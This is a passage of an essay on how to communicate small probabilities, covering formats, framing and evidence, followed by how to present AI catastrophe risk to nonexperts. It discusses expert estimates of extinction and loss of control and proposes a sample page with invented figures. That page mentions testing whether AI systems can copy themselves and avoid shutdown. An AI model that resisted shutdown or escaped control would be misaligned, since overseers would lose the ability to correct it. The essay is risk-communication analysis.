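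*Making Numbers Meaningful*, by Ancker and colleagues, found moderate to strong evidence that people calculate better with rates that have the same denominator. A narrative review summarised in *Strategies for communicating scientific evidence on healthcare to managers and the population* adds that people find denominators that are powers of ten, such as 100 or 1,000, easier to understand, and rounded numbers easier than decimals. Ancker and colleagues also cover a large study in which people remembered whole-number percentages best, and each extra decimal place, up to three, made percentages harder to remember. "About 3 in 100,000" is therefore probably a better way to state a risk than "0.00333%".

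A common denominator works best when the risks are of similar size. Suppose one risk is 1 in 100 and another is 1 in 10 million. If both are given per 10 million, the larger one becomes 100,000 in 10 million. This makes the difference obvious, but few people have a feeling for either number. If both are given per 100, the smaller one becomes 0.00001 in 100, which is even harder to grasp.

Giving absolute risks alongside a relative one means that readers don't have to guess the starting risk, as some readers of the BBC's mushroom story did. Stating the difference between the absolute risks may also help. In one of the review's examples, a patient reads that the chance of a bad outcome is 4% with one drug and 6% with another. The patient may see the 6% as less threatening if the leaflet also gives the difference of two percentage points, though the evidence for this is weak.

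### Icon arrays

An icon array can make the same risk seem smaller or larger, depending on its design. It is a grid of small figures, some of them coloured, so a 4% risk might appear as 100 people with four in red. Ancker and colleagues found strong evidence that people perceive a risk as smaller when they see such a grid than when they read the number. But if the designer shows only the four red figures, people perceive the risk as larger than when they read the number.

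Adding the full grid to a leaflet that says "4 in 100" doesn't seem to change how large the risk seems to readers. Adding the grid to a 1-in-X number can make the risk seem smaller, which partly cancels that format's tendency to make risks seem larger. Drawing people in the grid instead of plain blocks doesn't change how large the risk seems, but it helps readers remember the number.

The choice of graphic may make little difference to how well people compare risks. *How Should We Communicate Information Regarding Birth Choices to Women?* describes a randomised survey that compared seven formats, including words, pie charts and icon arrays, for risks as low as 0.4 in 100. People picked the larger of two risks about equally well with every graphic. For the lowest risk, words were the format they felt they understood least well.

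Icon arrays become impractical below about 1 in 1,000. *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* points out that small probabilities are hard to draw because the denominator has to be so large. A page can hold 1,000 recognisable figures, but a million dots spaced a millimetre apart would cover a square metre, and 30 million would cover a square about 5.5 metres across. Even if someone printed sheets that large, one coloured dot in 10 million would look much the same as one in a million.

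Still, researchers have used an icon array for a risk this small. In April 2021, US health agencies recommended pausing the Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 vaccine after a few people developed dangerous blood clots. *Icon arrays reduce concern over COVID-19 vaccine side effects* reports experiments in which this news made people more averse to the vaccine, but seeing the risk as an icon array prevented that increase. According to *Narrative visualizations*, the array had one marked dot among a million.

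That is good evidence that an icon array can reassure people about a very small risk, but it doesn't show that they could tell how small the risk was. If the risk had been 1 in 10,000, the array would have had 100 marked dots, still only 0.01% of the total, and might have reassured people almost as much.

### Ladders and logarithmic scales

A risk ladder shows a risk on a vertical scale, usually with other risks marked above and below it. On an ordinary scale, tiny risks are squashed together at the bottom. If a 10-centimetre ladder runs from 0 to 1%, a one-in-a-million risk is a hundredth of a millimetre from the bottom. A ladder that placed a 1-in-30-million risk one millimetre above zero would need to be 300 metres tall to reach 1%.

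A logarithmic scale solves this problem by making every step a factor of ten. The distance from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 is then the same as the distance from 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million, so a wide range of risks fits on one page. The Paling scale, a well-known example, places a new risk among familiar ones on such a scale.

Ancker and colleagues found strong evidence that people perceive a risk as larger, and worry more about it, when they see it on such a line than when they read it as 1 in X. But the lines also showed other risks for comparison, so it isn't clear whether the scale or the comparisons caused the difference. The finding is also only about how large a single risk seems. *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* says it is unclear whether these scales help people judge how much larger one risk is than another.

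People who read a logarithmic scale as an ordinary one will make large errors. The midpoint between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 on a logarithmic scale is 1 in 1,000, but someone who takes the midpoint to be the average will read it as about 1 in 200. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* reports that experts misread these scales too, and that people have particular trouble with negative exponents such as 10⁻⁴. Labeling each mark with its probability, in the form "1 in 10,000", should help because readers then don't need to know how the scale works.

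A risk's position on the ladder can also influence people. In 1994, Peter Sandman, Neil Weinstein and Paul Miller asked people to imagine finding radon or asbestos in their homes. The same risk seemed more threatening when it was higher on the ladder. If a designer ends the ladder at 1 in 1,000, a 1-in-10,000 risk will be near the top, but if the ladder continues to 1 in 1, the same risk will be much lower.

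### Micromorts

The decision analyst Ronald Howard proposed measuring small risks of death in micromorts, each a one-in-a-million chance of dying. A risk of 1 in 100,000 is 10 micromorts, and a risk of 1 in 10 million is 0.1. The statistician David Spiegelhalter has popularised the unit with everyday examples. Driving about 230 miles in Britain carries a risk of roughly one micromort, as does riding a motorcycle about 6 miles.

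Micromorts give every risk a denominator of a million, so a larger number always means a larger risk. They also connect an abstract probability to things people do. Research on other formats gives some support to both features, but nobody appears to have tested whether micromorts themselves improve people's judgments. Ancker and colleagues' comparison of how number formats affect the perceived size of a risk included studies of "heart age", which expresses a person's risk of heart disease as an age, but none of micromorts.

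The micromort describes the risk to one person, which is a drawback for disasters that kill many people at once. If a million people each take a separate one-micromort risk, about one of them will die. If they all share a one-in-a-million risk of dying in the same explosion, most likely nobody will die, but all of them might. Each person faces one micromort in both cases.

### Simulated experience

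A communicator can let people experience a probability instead of describing it, for example by having them click a button that produces random outcomes. In 2013, Christine Kaufmann, Martin Weber and Emily Haisley tested this approach with investments. Participants divided money between a safe fund and a risky one after seeing the risk as numbers, as a graph, as a series of simulated returns, or in a tool that combined these. People who used the combined tool invested more in the risky fund. They also estimated its chance of losing money more accurately, which suggests that their extra risk-taking wasn't simply a mistake.

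Simulation can also help with probability puzzles, because people who can't work out a formula can still count how often something happens. In 2011, Robin Hogarth and Emre Soyer gave people seven well-known problems, including some about updating on new evidence. Participants with and without statistical training answered more accurately when they could run simulations and watch the results.

Ancker, Benda and Zikmund-Fisher (2024), in *Insufficient evidence for interactive or animated graphics for communicating probability*, found that simulations of health risks didn't improve knowledge, recall or perceptions of risk compared with static graphics. Some simulations used a spinner that patients could click, and others used a slide show of people with and without a condition. A few did better than numbers alone, but a static graphic might have done just as well. Only 24 of the 181 studies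 of health graphics they reviewed had tested anything animated or interactive.

Simulations may work better for finance and puzzles because the outcomes are common enough to appear in a short sample, while a rare disaster may never appear. Someone clicking nonstop, once a second, would need about eight days to have an even chance of seeing a one-in-a-million event. A designer could make the disaster appear once in every 100 clicks, but this would exaggerate the risk 10,000 times. Anyone who clicks for only a few minutes will probably underweight the disaster, as Hertwig's students did with rare losses.

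Summarising past outcomes can make this problem worse. *Super-underweighting of rare events with repeated descriptive* (2016) reports three experiments in which people chose repeatedly between safe and risky options. Those who also saw regular summaries of past outcomes gave rare events even less weight. The summaries were accurate, but they repeatedly showed people how seldom anything went wrong. A monthly safety bulletin that reports no accidents could have the same effect.

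### A number on its own

People often ignore probabilities even when they have them. *High Stakes Decision Making* (Kunreuther, Meyer and colleagues, 2001) describes a study in which only 22% of people judging risky business decisions asked for any information about probabilities. Another group received exact probabilities, but fewer than 20% of them mentioned probability when they explained their thinking.

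One reason may be that a tiny probability means little on its own. *Making Low Probabilities Useful* (Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman, 2001) tested whether people could use the stated probability of a serious accident to judge how safe different chemical plants were. People barely distinguished a risk of 1 in 100,000 from one of 1 in 10 million. If these were each resident's yearly chance of dying, a town of 100,000 could expect one death a year at the higher risk and one a century at the lower.

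The three researchers then gave people comparisons with other risks, such as fatal car accidents. They concluded that people need "fairly rich context information" before they can judge differences between low probabilities. The comparisons should describe situations with known probabilities, so that people can draw on their feelings about those situations.

Comparing small risks with a single familiar one may not be enough to tell them apart. Roughly 1 in 8,000 Americans dies in a road accident each year, so a plant with a risk of 1 in 100,000 and one with a risk of 1 in 10 million are both much less dangerous than traffic. A reader who learns this may conclude that both plants are safe and miss that one is 100 times as dangerous as the other. The reader also needs a familiar risk that lies between the two, or one close to each.

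Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman explained their results with the psychologist Christopher Hsee's idea of evaluability, which is how easily people can tell whether a value is good or bad without seeing alternatives. Hsee asked people what they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered more if it was the one that looked new, because a torn cover is obviously bad but few people know how many entries a music dictionary should have. People who saw both offered more for the one with 20,000 entries.

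The same thing can happen when lives are at stake. Kunreuther, Meyer and colleagues describe an experiment in which people valued airport safety equipment. Some read that it would save 150 lives, and others that it would save a percentage of 150 lives. People who read a percentage above 90% valued the equipment more than those who read that it would save 150 lives, even though 98% of 150 is only 147. Most people know that 98% is close to the maximum, but they have nothing to compare 150 with. People who saw both options together would presumably have preferred to save all 150.

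A probability of 1 in 10 million, like the number of entries in a dictionary, is useful to people when they have something to compare it with. Without a comparison, they learn only that the risk is small. This also explains how two voters could both call a risk "tiny" when one has read 1 in 100,000 and the other 1 in 10 million. If each had seen both numbers, they would almost certainly have treated them differently.

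Comparing risks makes people more sensitive to differences, but it doesn't necessarily improve their decisions. Someone who sees two plants side by side may focus on the 100-fold difference in risk and choose the safer one at any price, even when both are safe enough and the money would save more lives elsewhere. Adding the expected number of deaths would help because it shows how much the difference matters.

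### Who chooses the comparison?

Whoever chooses the comparison can influence the answer. A yearly risk of 1 in 100,000 looks small next to the risk of dying in a road accident but large next to the risk of being killed by lightning, which is less than 1 in 10 million a year in the United States, and both comparisons are accurate. The reference events in the extinction survey may have influenced people's estimates in the same way.

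People also notice when a company picks comparisons that suit it. *Purposes for Providing Risk Comparisons*, part of a manual for managers of chemical plants, warns that comparisons aimed at minimising a risk irritate the public, who have good reasons to distrust them. The manual's *Appendix B Tables List* adds that comparing a plant's risks to those of smoking or driving without a seat belt is seldom appropriate or successful, even when the numbers are correct. Unlike smokers, families living next to a plant may never have agreed to the risk.

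Leaving out comparisons may also bias readers by encouraging probability neglect. It is fairer to show several familiar risks, some larger and some smaller than the one in question, including some that people on both sides of a dispute would accept.

Dryhurst and Freeman (2022), in *Communicating risks*, argue that people need context for a risk's impact as well as its likelihood, so that they can weigh the costs and benefits of possible responses. Events with the same probability can deserve very different responses. A list that puts a chemical disaster next to a lightning strike compares their probabilities correctly but may suggest that they are equally serious.

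| Format | Error it can reduce | Error it can introduce | Smallest probability in these experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| A number next to a word | Taking "rare" to mean 18% | A wide range hides large differences | 1 in 2,500 |
| One common denominator | Thinking 1 in 384 is more than 1 in 112 | Very large or very small numbers when the risks differ greatly | 1 in 384 |
| Absolute risk next to relative risk | Guessing the starting point of "double the risk" | A small absolute number may look like zero | About 1 in 100 |
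| Icon array | Too much alarm about a rare harm | 1 in 1 million and 1 in 10 million look alike | 1 in 1 million |
| Logarithmic scale | Squashing all small risks together | Reading tenfold steps as equal amounts | Unclear (the review's example is 1 in 100) |
| Micromorts | Confusion over decimals and changing denominators | Treating one shared disaster like many separate deaths | Apparently untested |
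| Simulated experience | Misjudging common losses and probability puzzles | A rare event may never appear | Mostly outcomes common enough to appear in a short sample |
| Several familiar risks for comparison | Treating all tiny probabilities alike | The choice of comparisons steers the answer | 1 in 10 million |

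## How should the risk of AI catastrophe be presented to nonexperts?

Nobody can measure the risk of AI catastrophe, so presenters can only report people's judgments of it. These judgments differ by several orders of magnitude, partly because people have different outcomes and time periods in mind.

In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI, a previous employer, were "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), publicly agreed. Hubinger wrote that AI "could kill all humans", put the chance at more than 10% within a decade, and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligent systems. According to Fortune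 (2026), Coxon's post had over 100 million views within days. A similar resignation post by the OpenAI researcher Jan Leike in 2024 had 6.1 million.

### The aircraft with a one-in-ten chance of disaster

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* compared AI to aviation by asking readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe and that the company can't yet make it safe.

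This comparison accurately reflects how much risk people tolerate. Extinction would kill everyone, so a 10% risk of extinction is at least a 10% risk of death for each reader, and hardly anyone would board a plane at those odds. People accept risks this large when they expect enough in return, as some patients do with major surgery. But nobody can opt out of an AI catastrophe the way they can refuse an operation or a flight.

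The aircraft comparison misleads readers about where the number comes from. A passenger who hears that an aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of disaster will probably assume that engineers counted failures. If one flight in ten crashed, there would be an 88% chance of at least one crash in 20 flights, so people would soon notice a badly wrong estimate. Hubinger's figure is a personal judgment, and someone else could study the same evidence and say 0.1%. Axios itself notes that inside an AI company, 10% can be "shorthand for enormous uncertainty". According to Axios, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has given a figure of 10% to 20%, but told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess".

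The lack of measurement isn't reassuring, though. If Boeing's head of safety had only a hunch that a new aircraft was this dangerous, regulators would ground it until someone tested it.

Readers may also confuse the time periods. Someone about to board a plane is thinking of a few hours, while Hubinger's estimate covers ten years. A 10% risk over ten years, spread evenly, is about 1% a year, or 1 in 35,000 a day.

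### Estimates of different things

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, points out that Hubinger's figure is close to the 10% median AI researchers gave in 2022 for losing control of AI. But the question they answered included permanent disempowerment and had no deadline, so someone could coherently give 10% to that and 1% to extinction within ten years.

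One person's estimate can change meaning as journalists repeat it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios there was a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, gives Amodei's estimate as 10% to 25% and describes it as the probability that AI destroys humanity. A permanent AI-assisted dictatorship would surely count as things going really badly, but it wouldn't destroy humanity.

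| Source of the estimate | Estimate | Outcome | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | More than 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% to 20% | AI causes human extinction | None reported |
| Dario Amodei | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None reported |
| AI researchers in 2023 (median) | 5% | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | None |
| AI experts in the 2022 tournament (median) | 3% | AI causes human extinction | 2100 |
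| Superforecasters in the same tournament (median) | 0.38% | AI causes human extinction | 2100 |

A presenter should therefore choose one event and one period, and either leave out estimates of anything else or print the difference beside them.

The purpose of an estimate matters too. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, distinguish estimates meant for prediction from those meant to set priorities or help people coordinate. They describe Martin Hellman's estimate of a 10% risk of nuclear war within a century, a figure he deliberately kept low so that people could agree on it. Someone who took it as his best guess would underestimate how worried he was.

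### One number or a range?

Giving a range instead of a single number shows how much estimates disagree, but a single number is easy to remember and people often misread ranges. Rowe and Beard give the example of a model whose 90% confidence range for the yearly risk of accidental nuclear war between the US and Russia was 0.001% to 7%. They warn that journalists and policymakers tend to turn a range like this into one number, such as the middle or one of the ends. Even the middle is ambiguous, because the average of the two ends is about 3.5% but the midpoint on a logarithmic scale is about 0.08%.

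Other people may conclude from such a wide range of estimates that experts know nothing and that the risk can be ignored. Rowe and Beard argue that an upper end of 7% is itself a reason to pay attention. They are right if the decision depends on expected loss, because most of that loss comes from the high estimates.

Presenters can also show the spread of the estimates. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates argues that "means are misleading" when uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude, and prefers a diagram of the whole distribution. For nonexperts, the diagram could be a row of dots, one for each expert, above a scale with every mark labelled.

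The range also depends on whose estimates it includes. A journalist who quotes Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy will give a range from below 0.01% to 99.99%, from which readers learn little about what most experts think. The range of the middle half of a group's estimates is more informative. In the 2022 tournament, according to *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the middle half of AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%, and the middle half of superforecasters' estimates ranged from nearly zero to 1%.

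*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many AI experts have had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety, and that those least familiar with them are the least worried. Presenting only the best-informed experts' views could still skew the picture, because worry may have led them to read about the subject rather than the other way round. A presenter should therefore show the views of the more and less familiar experts separately.

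Readers also need to know about conflicts of interest. Some people dismissed Hubinger's warning as marketing because Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. Others might trust it more because it could have hurt the sale.

### Confidence is not the same as likelihood

Two risks can have the same probability but very different evidence behind them. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change therefore reports confidence separately from probability. Rowe and Beard quote its finding that 1983 to 2012 was "likely" the warmest 30-year period in the Northern Hemisphere for 1,400 years, with "medium confidence". "Likely" describes the probability, and the confidence rating reflects the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree about it.

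By these standards, any estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe deserves low confidence. But readers could easily take "a 5% risk (low confidence)" to mean that the risk is probably below 5%. A presenter should add that the true risk could be lower or higher.

The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and the economist Richard Zeckhauser add a third element to confidence, which is how much an estimate might change in response to new information. This can help legislators choose between acting now and waiting. If a study due next year might move the estimate from 5% to 20%, they may want to wait for it or pass a law they can easily tighten. If nothing is likely to change the estimate for a decade, they gain little by waiting.

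### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

In 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues published five experiments, with 5,780 people in total, on whether stating uncertainty reduces trust. One ran on the BBC News website. People read figures on subjects such as unemployment, with or without a statement of how uncertain they were. A numerical range reduced trust only slightly, if at all. Vague wording, such as a remark that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower, reduced it more.

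This is encouraging, but the ranges for unemployment were narrow, and experts broadly agreed about them. In a review published the same year, Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice found that disagreement among scientists was more likely than error ranges to affect audiences negatively. In 2007, Laure Cabantous reported that 78 French actuaries charged more to insure against a loss when experts disagreed about its probability than when the experts shared an imprecise estimate. So the same range might alarm people more if a presenter attributes its two ends to opposing groups of experts.

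Recent experiments on AI concern more ordinary risks. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), the people who understood AI chatbots the least began by trusting them the most. Reading about the risks lowered people's trust in the chatbots, and warnings written specifically about health lowered it more than general ones, even though everyone saw health-related examples. This suggests that a warning works better when it concerns the decision people face, but the experiment measured trust in the chatbots, not in whoever wrote the warning.

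Nobody appears to have run a randomized experiment comparing ways of presenting the probability of AI catastrophe. The closest study on catastrophe is the Harvard survey, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, in which 96% of respondents agreed after a talk that the risk should be a global priority. Since everyone heard the same talk, the result can't show which way of presenting the risk works best.

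### From 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6

Presenters could estimate the risk from how often similar things have happened instead of relying on personal judgment, but the result depends on which sets of similar cases, called reference classes, they choose and how they combine them. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, by the economist Zach Freitas-Groff, collects several reference classes for the risk that superhuman AI will cause human extinction by 2070. The resulting estimates range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, which is about 1,700 times as high.

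| AI is like... | Lowest and highest estimates | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| A more intelligent species, which may drive others to extinction | 0 to 67% | 6.7% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 0.6% to 6.3% | 3.9% |
| The AI systems that exist today | 0 to 0.1% | 0.07% |
| Known threats to humanity, such as asteroids | 0 to 0.06% | 0.005% |

There is a good objection to every row. Humans wiped out other species partly by hunting them and taking their land, and AI might have no reason to do either. Asteroids don't have goals, whereas an AI might. As titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the record of today's AI systems concerns the wrong technology, because people worry about systems that nobody has built yet.

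The estimate from earlier inventions depends heavily on how one counts them. None has caused human extinction, so Freitas-Groff needed a starting assumption. Under the assumption in the report, after n inventions that didn't cause extinction, the next has a 0.5 / (n + 1) chance of causing it. Counting 81 separate inventions gives 0.6%, while grouping the same history into seven broad types gives about 6%.

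Critics call this kind of argument "reference-class tennis", because each side answers the other's comparison with one of its own. Freitas-Groff replies that it at least shows which comparison a person must rely on to reach a high or low figure. Narayanan and Kapoor think the comparisons provide no evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They have the better case if the aim is to find the probability. But the comparisons can still show a voter why they disagree with a neighbour, for example because the neighbour thinks of AI as a new species and the voter thinks of it as another invention.

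### Comparing AI with aircraft and nuclear power

Regulators in other industries have decided how much risk is too much. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, report that in US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. British regulators consider a nuclear plant's yearly risk of death to a member of the public "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million.

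Presenters need to convert these limits to a common period. Printing Hubinger's 10% next to aviation's 1 in a billion an hour would make AI's risk look 100 million times the aviation limit. But 10% over a decade is about 1 in 830,000 an hour, or roughly 1,200 times the limit. Even this comparison is imperfect, because an aircraft carries a few hundred people and regulators often set stricter limits for larger accidents. According to Koessler and colleagues, regulators' limits for an accident that kills 1,000 people range from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year.

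The limit for individuals is easier to apply. Many regulators limit a person's risk of death to 1 in a million a year, and extinction would kill everyone. If the superforecasters' 0.38% by 2100 were spread evenly, it would be about 1 in 20,000 a year, 50 times this limit. Hubinger's estimate would be about 10,000 times the limit. A legislator who accepted the limit could therefore conclude that AI is too dangerous whichever of these two estimates they believed, but not if they believed the public's estimate of 1 in 30 million.

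Whether the limit should apply to AI is a separate question. Regulators sometimes allow more risk in return for greater benefits, and US nuclear regulators compared nuclear power with coal when they set their limit. Nuclear engineers can also estimate a plant's risk partly from how often its pumps and valves fail. Printing an official limit beside a guess about AI risk may make the guess seem more reliable than it is.

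There is no official limit on the risk of AI catastrophe. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) says that no major jurisdiction has publicly decided what failure rates are acceptable for high-risk AI. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). These are levels of ability, such as skill at designing weapons, that trigger extra precautions. Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies also set limits on risk and use them to choose the capability thresholds, but warn that a strict limit would tempt companies to produce low risk estimates.

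In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that if we accept a 1-in-10-million yearly chance of a nuclear meltdown, the acceptable chance of extinction must be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. He adds that today's AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous. Multiplying these figures gives a current risk of about 1 in 1,000. If that is a yearly risk, it comes to roughly 10% over a century, much lower than Hubinger's 10% in a decade. Few readers would work this out, so a presenter who quotes a multiple should also give the estimate behind it.

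How much risk to accept isn't purely a scientific question. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) notes that Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis for nuclear power, thought the answer had to take public values into account. Presenters should therefore show any limit on acceptable risk separately from the risk estimates, and say who set the limit and what it was set for.

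### The case for giving no number

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments would be better off without probability estimates of AI catastrophe. They write that if two people announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, nobody would take it seriously without evidence. Governments owe an explanation to people whose freedom they restrict, they argue, and a guess doesn't provide one. They also argue that experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears.

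But readers who are given only words have to supply their own numbers. Anthropic's share prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts nearly 70,000 words in it on risks of all kinds, more than four times as many as in Meta's. Yet in the passages that Mills and Nolan quote, Anthropic gives no probability of catastrophe. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano on a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control of AI. Axios wrote that researchers had acknowledged a "non-zero chance" of AI killing off humanity, a phrase that covers both 1 in 30 million and 1 in 10.

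One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be sure that restricting AI is unnecessary. Narayanan and Kapoor say that forecasters should keep publishing, as long as they explain their methods and evidence.

The argument against giving nonexperts a probability is strongest when the number appears alone in a headline. Someone who reads only "10% chance of extinction" would probably learn more from a paragraph of reasons with no number. The argument is weaker for a legislator deciding how much to spend on reducing the risk, because any amount implies some view of how large the risk is.

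### A proposed one-page presentation

The page below is an untested proposal that draws on evidence from medicine, insurance and other fields. Its estimates, costs and planned tests are invented, but its comparisons are real.

| Could AI kill most of humanity by 2036? | |
|---|---|
| Event | AI causes the deaths of at least half of the world's people, through an accident, deliberate misuse or a loss of control. |
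| Period | January 2027 to December 2036 |
| Estimates | We asked 60 AI researchers and 60 experienced forecasters. The middle half of the researchers gave 5,000 to 100,000 chances in a million (0.5% to 10%). The middle half of the forecasters gave 100 to 10,000 (0.01% to 1%). By all these estimates, the event probably won't happen. |
| Source | These are personal judgments. Nobody has measured this risk. |
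| Confidence | Low. There is little direct evidence, and experts disagree. The true risk could be lower or higher. |
| What would change the estimates | In 2029, independent testers will report whether AI systems can copy themselves and avoid being shut down. The researcher with the middle estimate (3%) sees a 1-in-5 chance that they can. This researcher would then say 7%, and otherwise 2%. |
| Decision | Should the US require outside safety tests before companies release new AI systems? This would cost $1 billion a year and delay some useful products. Supporters think it would cut the risk by a tenth. Opponents think it would do nothing. |

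| Comparison | Chances in a million |
|---|---|
| An asteroid causes human extinction in the next ten years | 1 |
| Lightning kills a given person during their lifetime | 3 |
| *AI event: low end of the forecasters' middle half* | *100* |
| *AI event: middle forecaster* | *1,000* |
| A given American dies in a road accident in the next ten years | 1,250 |
| *AI event: middle researcher* | *30,000* |
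| *AI event: high end of the researchers' middle half* | *100,000* |
| A coin lands heads three times in a row | 125,000 |

The second table should carry a note saying that it compares only how likely the events are, not how bad they would be.

The page gives every risk with the same denominator. It includes familiar events with probabilities below, within and above the range, because a list of only rare accidents could pull people's estimates down. It also states both the chance that the event happens and the chance that it doesn't. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) recommends giving only the chance of harm, since people may take more risks when they hear that something is 90% safe. That is reasonable advice for encouraging caution, but a presenter who wants to inform voters on both sides should give both figures.

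The middle researcher's answers are coherent because a fifth of 7% plus four fifths of 2% is 3%. If an expert's answers failed this check, the presenter could ask the expert to revise them before printing the page.

Legislators could also use a break-even figure, which is the lowest risk at which the law would be worth its cost of $10 billion over the ten years. If the event killed half of 340 million Americans, the law cut the risk by a tenth, and each expected death prevented were valued at $13 million, the break-even figure would be about 45 in a million. Nearly everyone finds it easier to say whether a risk is above or below a given level than to estimate it, and all the estimates on the page are above 45 in a million. But if the law cut the risk by only a thousandth, the break-even figure would be 4,500 in a million. The middle researcher would then support the law and the middle forecaster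 would oppose it, so the legislators might do better to argue about whether the tests would work.

### How to test it

A researcher could randomly give people one of four versions: a single number, a verbal warning, the estimates with their sources, or the full page. About 475 people per version would give a 90% chance of detecting a drop from 40% to 30% in the share who contradict themselves.

Afterwards, everyone would answer questions the page doesn't cover, so they couldn't copy its figures. They would estimate the risk by 2050 and by 2100, from AI and from any cause, for the general event and for one detailed scenario. Later they would answer one question again in a different format. The researcher should measure contradictions as ratios, because when probabilities are near zero, even large errors look trivial in percentage points.

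Coherence alone isn't enough, because a person who answers 50% to everything never breaks these rules. The researcher should therefore split the people who see numbers into two equal groups and make all the AI estimates 100 times lower for one of them. More than half of the forecasters' estimates would then be below the break-even figure of 45 in a million, so support for the law should be lower in that group. If it weren't, that would suggest probability neglect.

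The researcher could check accuracy by using the same layout for a risk with a known frequency, such as a vaccine side effect. Other questions could measure whether people trusted the page's author and whether they understood that the AI estimates were judgments. A follow-up two weeks later would show what participants remembered. The researcher should also tell participants at the end of each session that the AI estimates were invented, or some may repeat the numbers.
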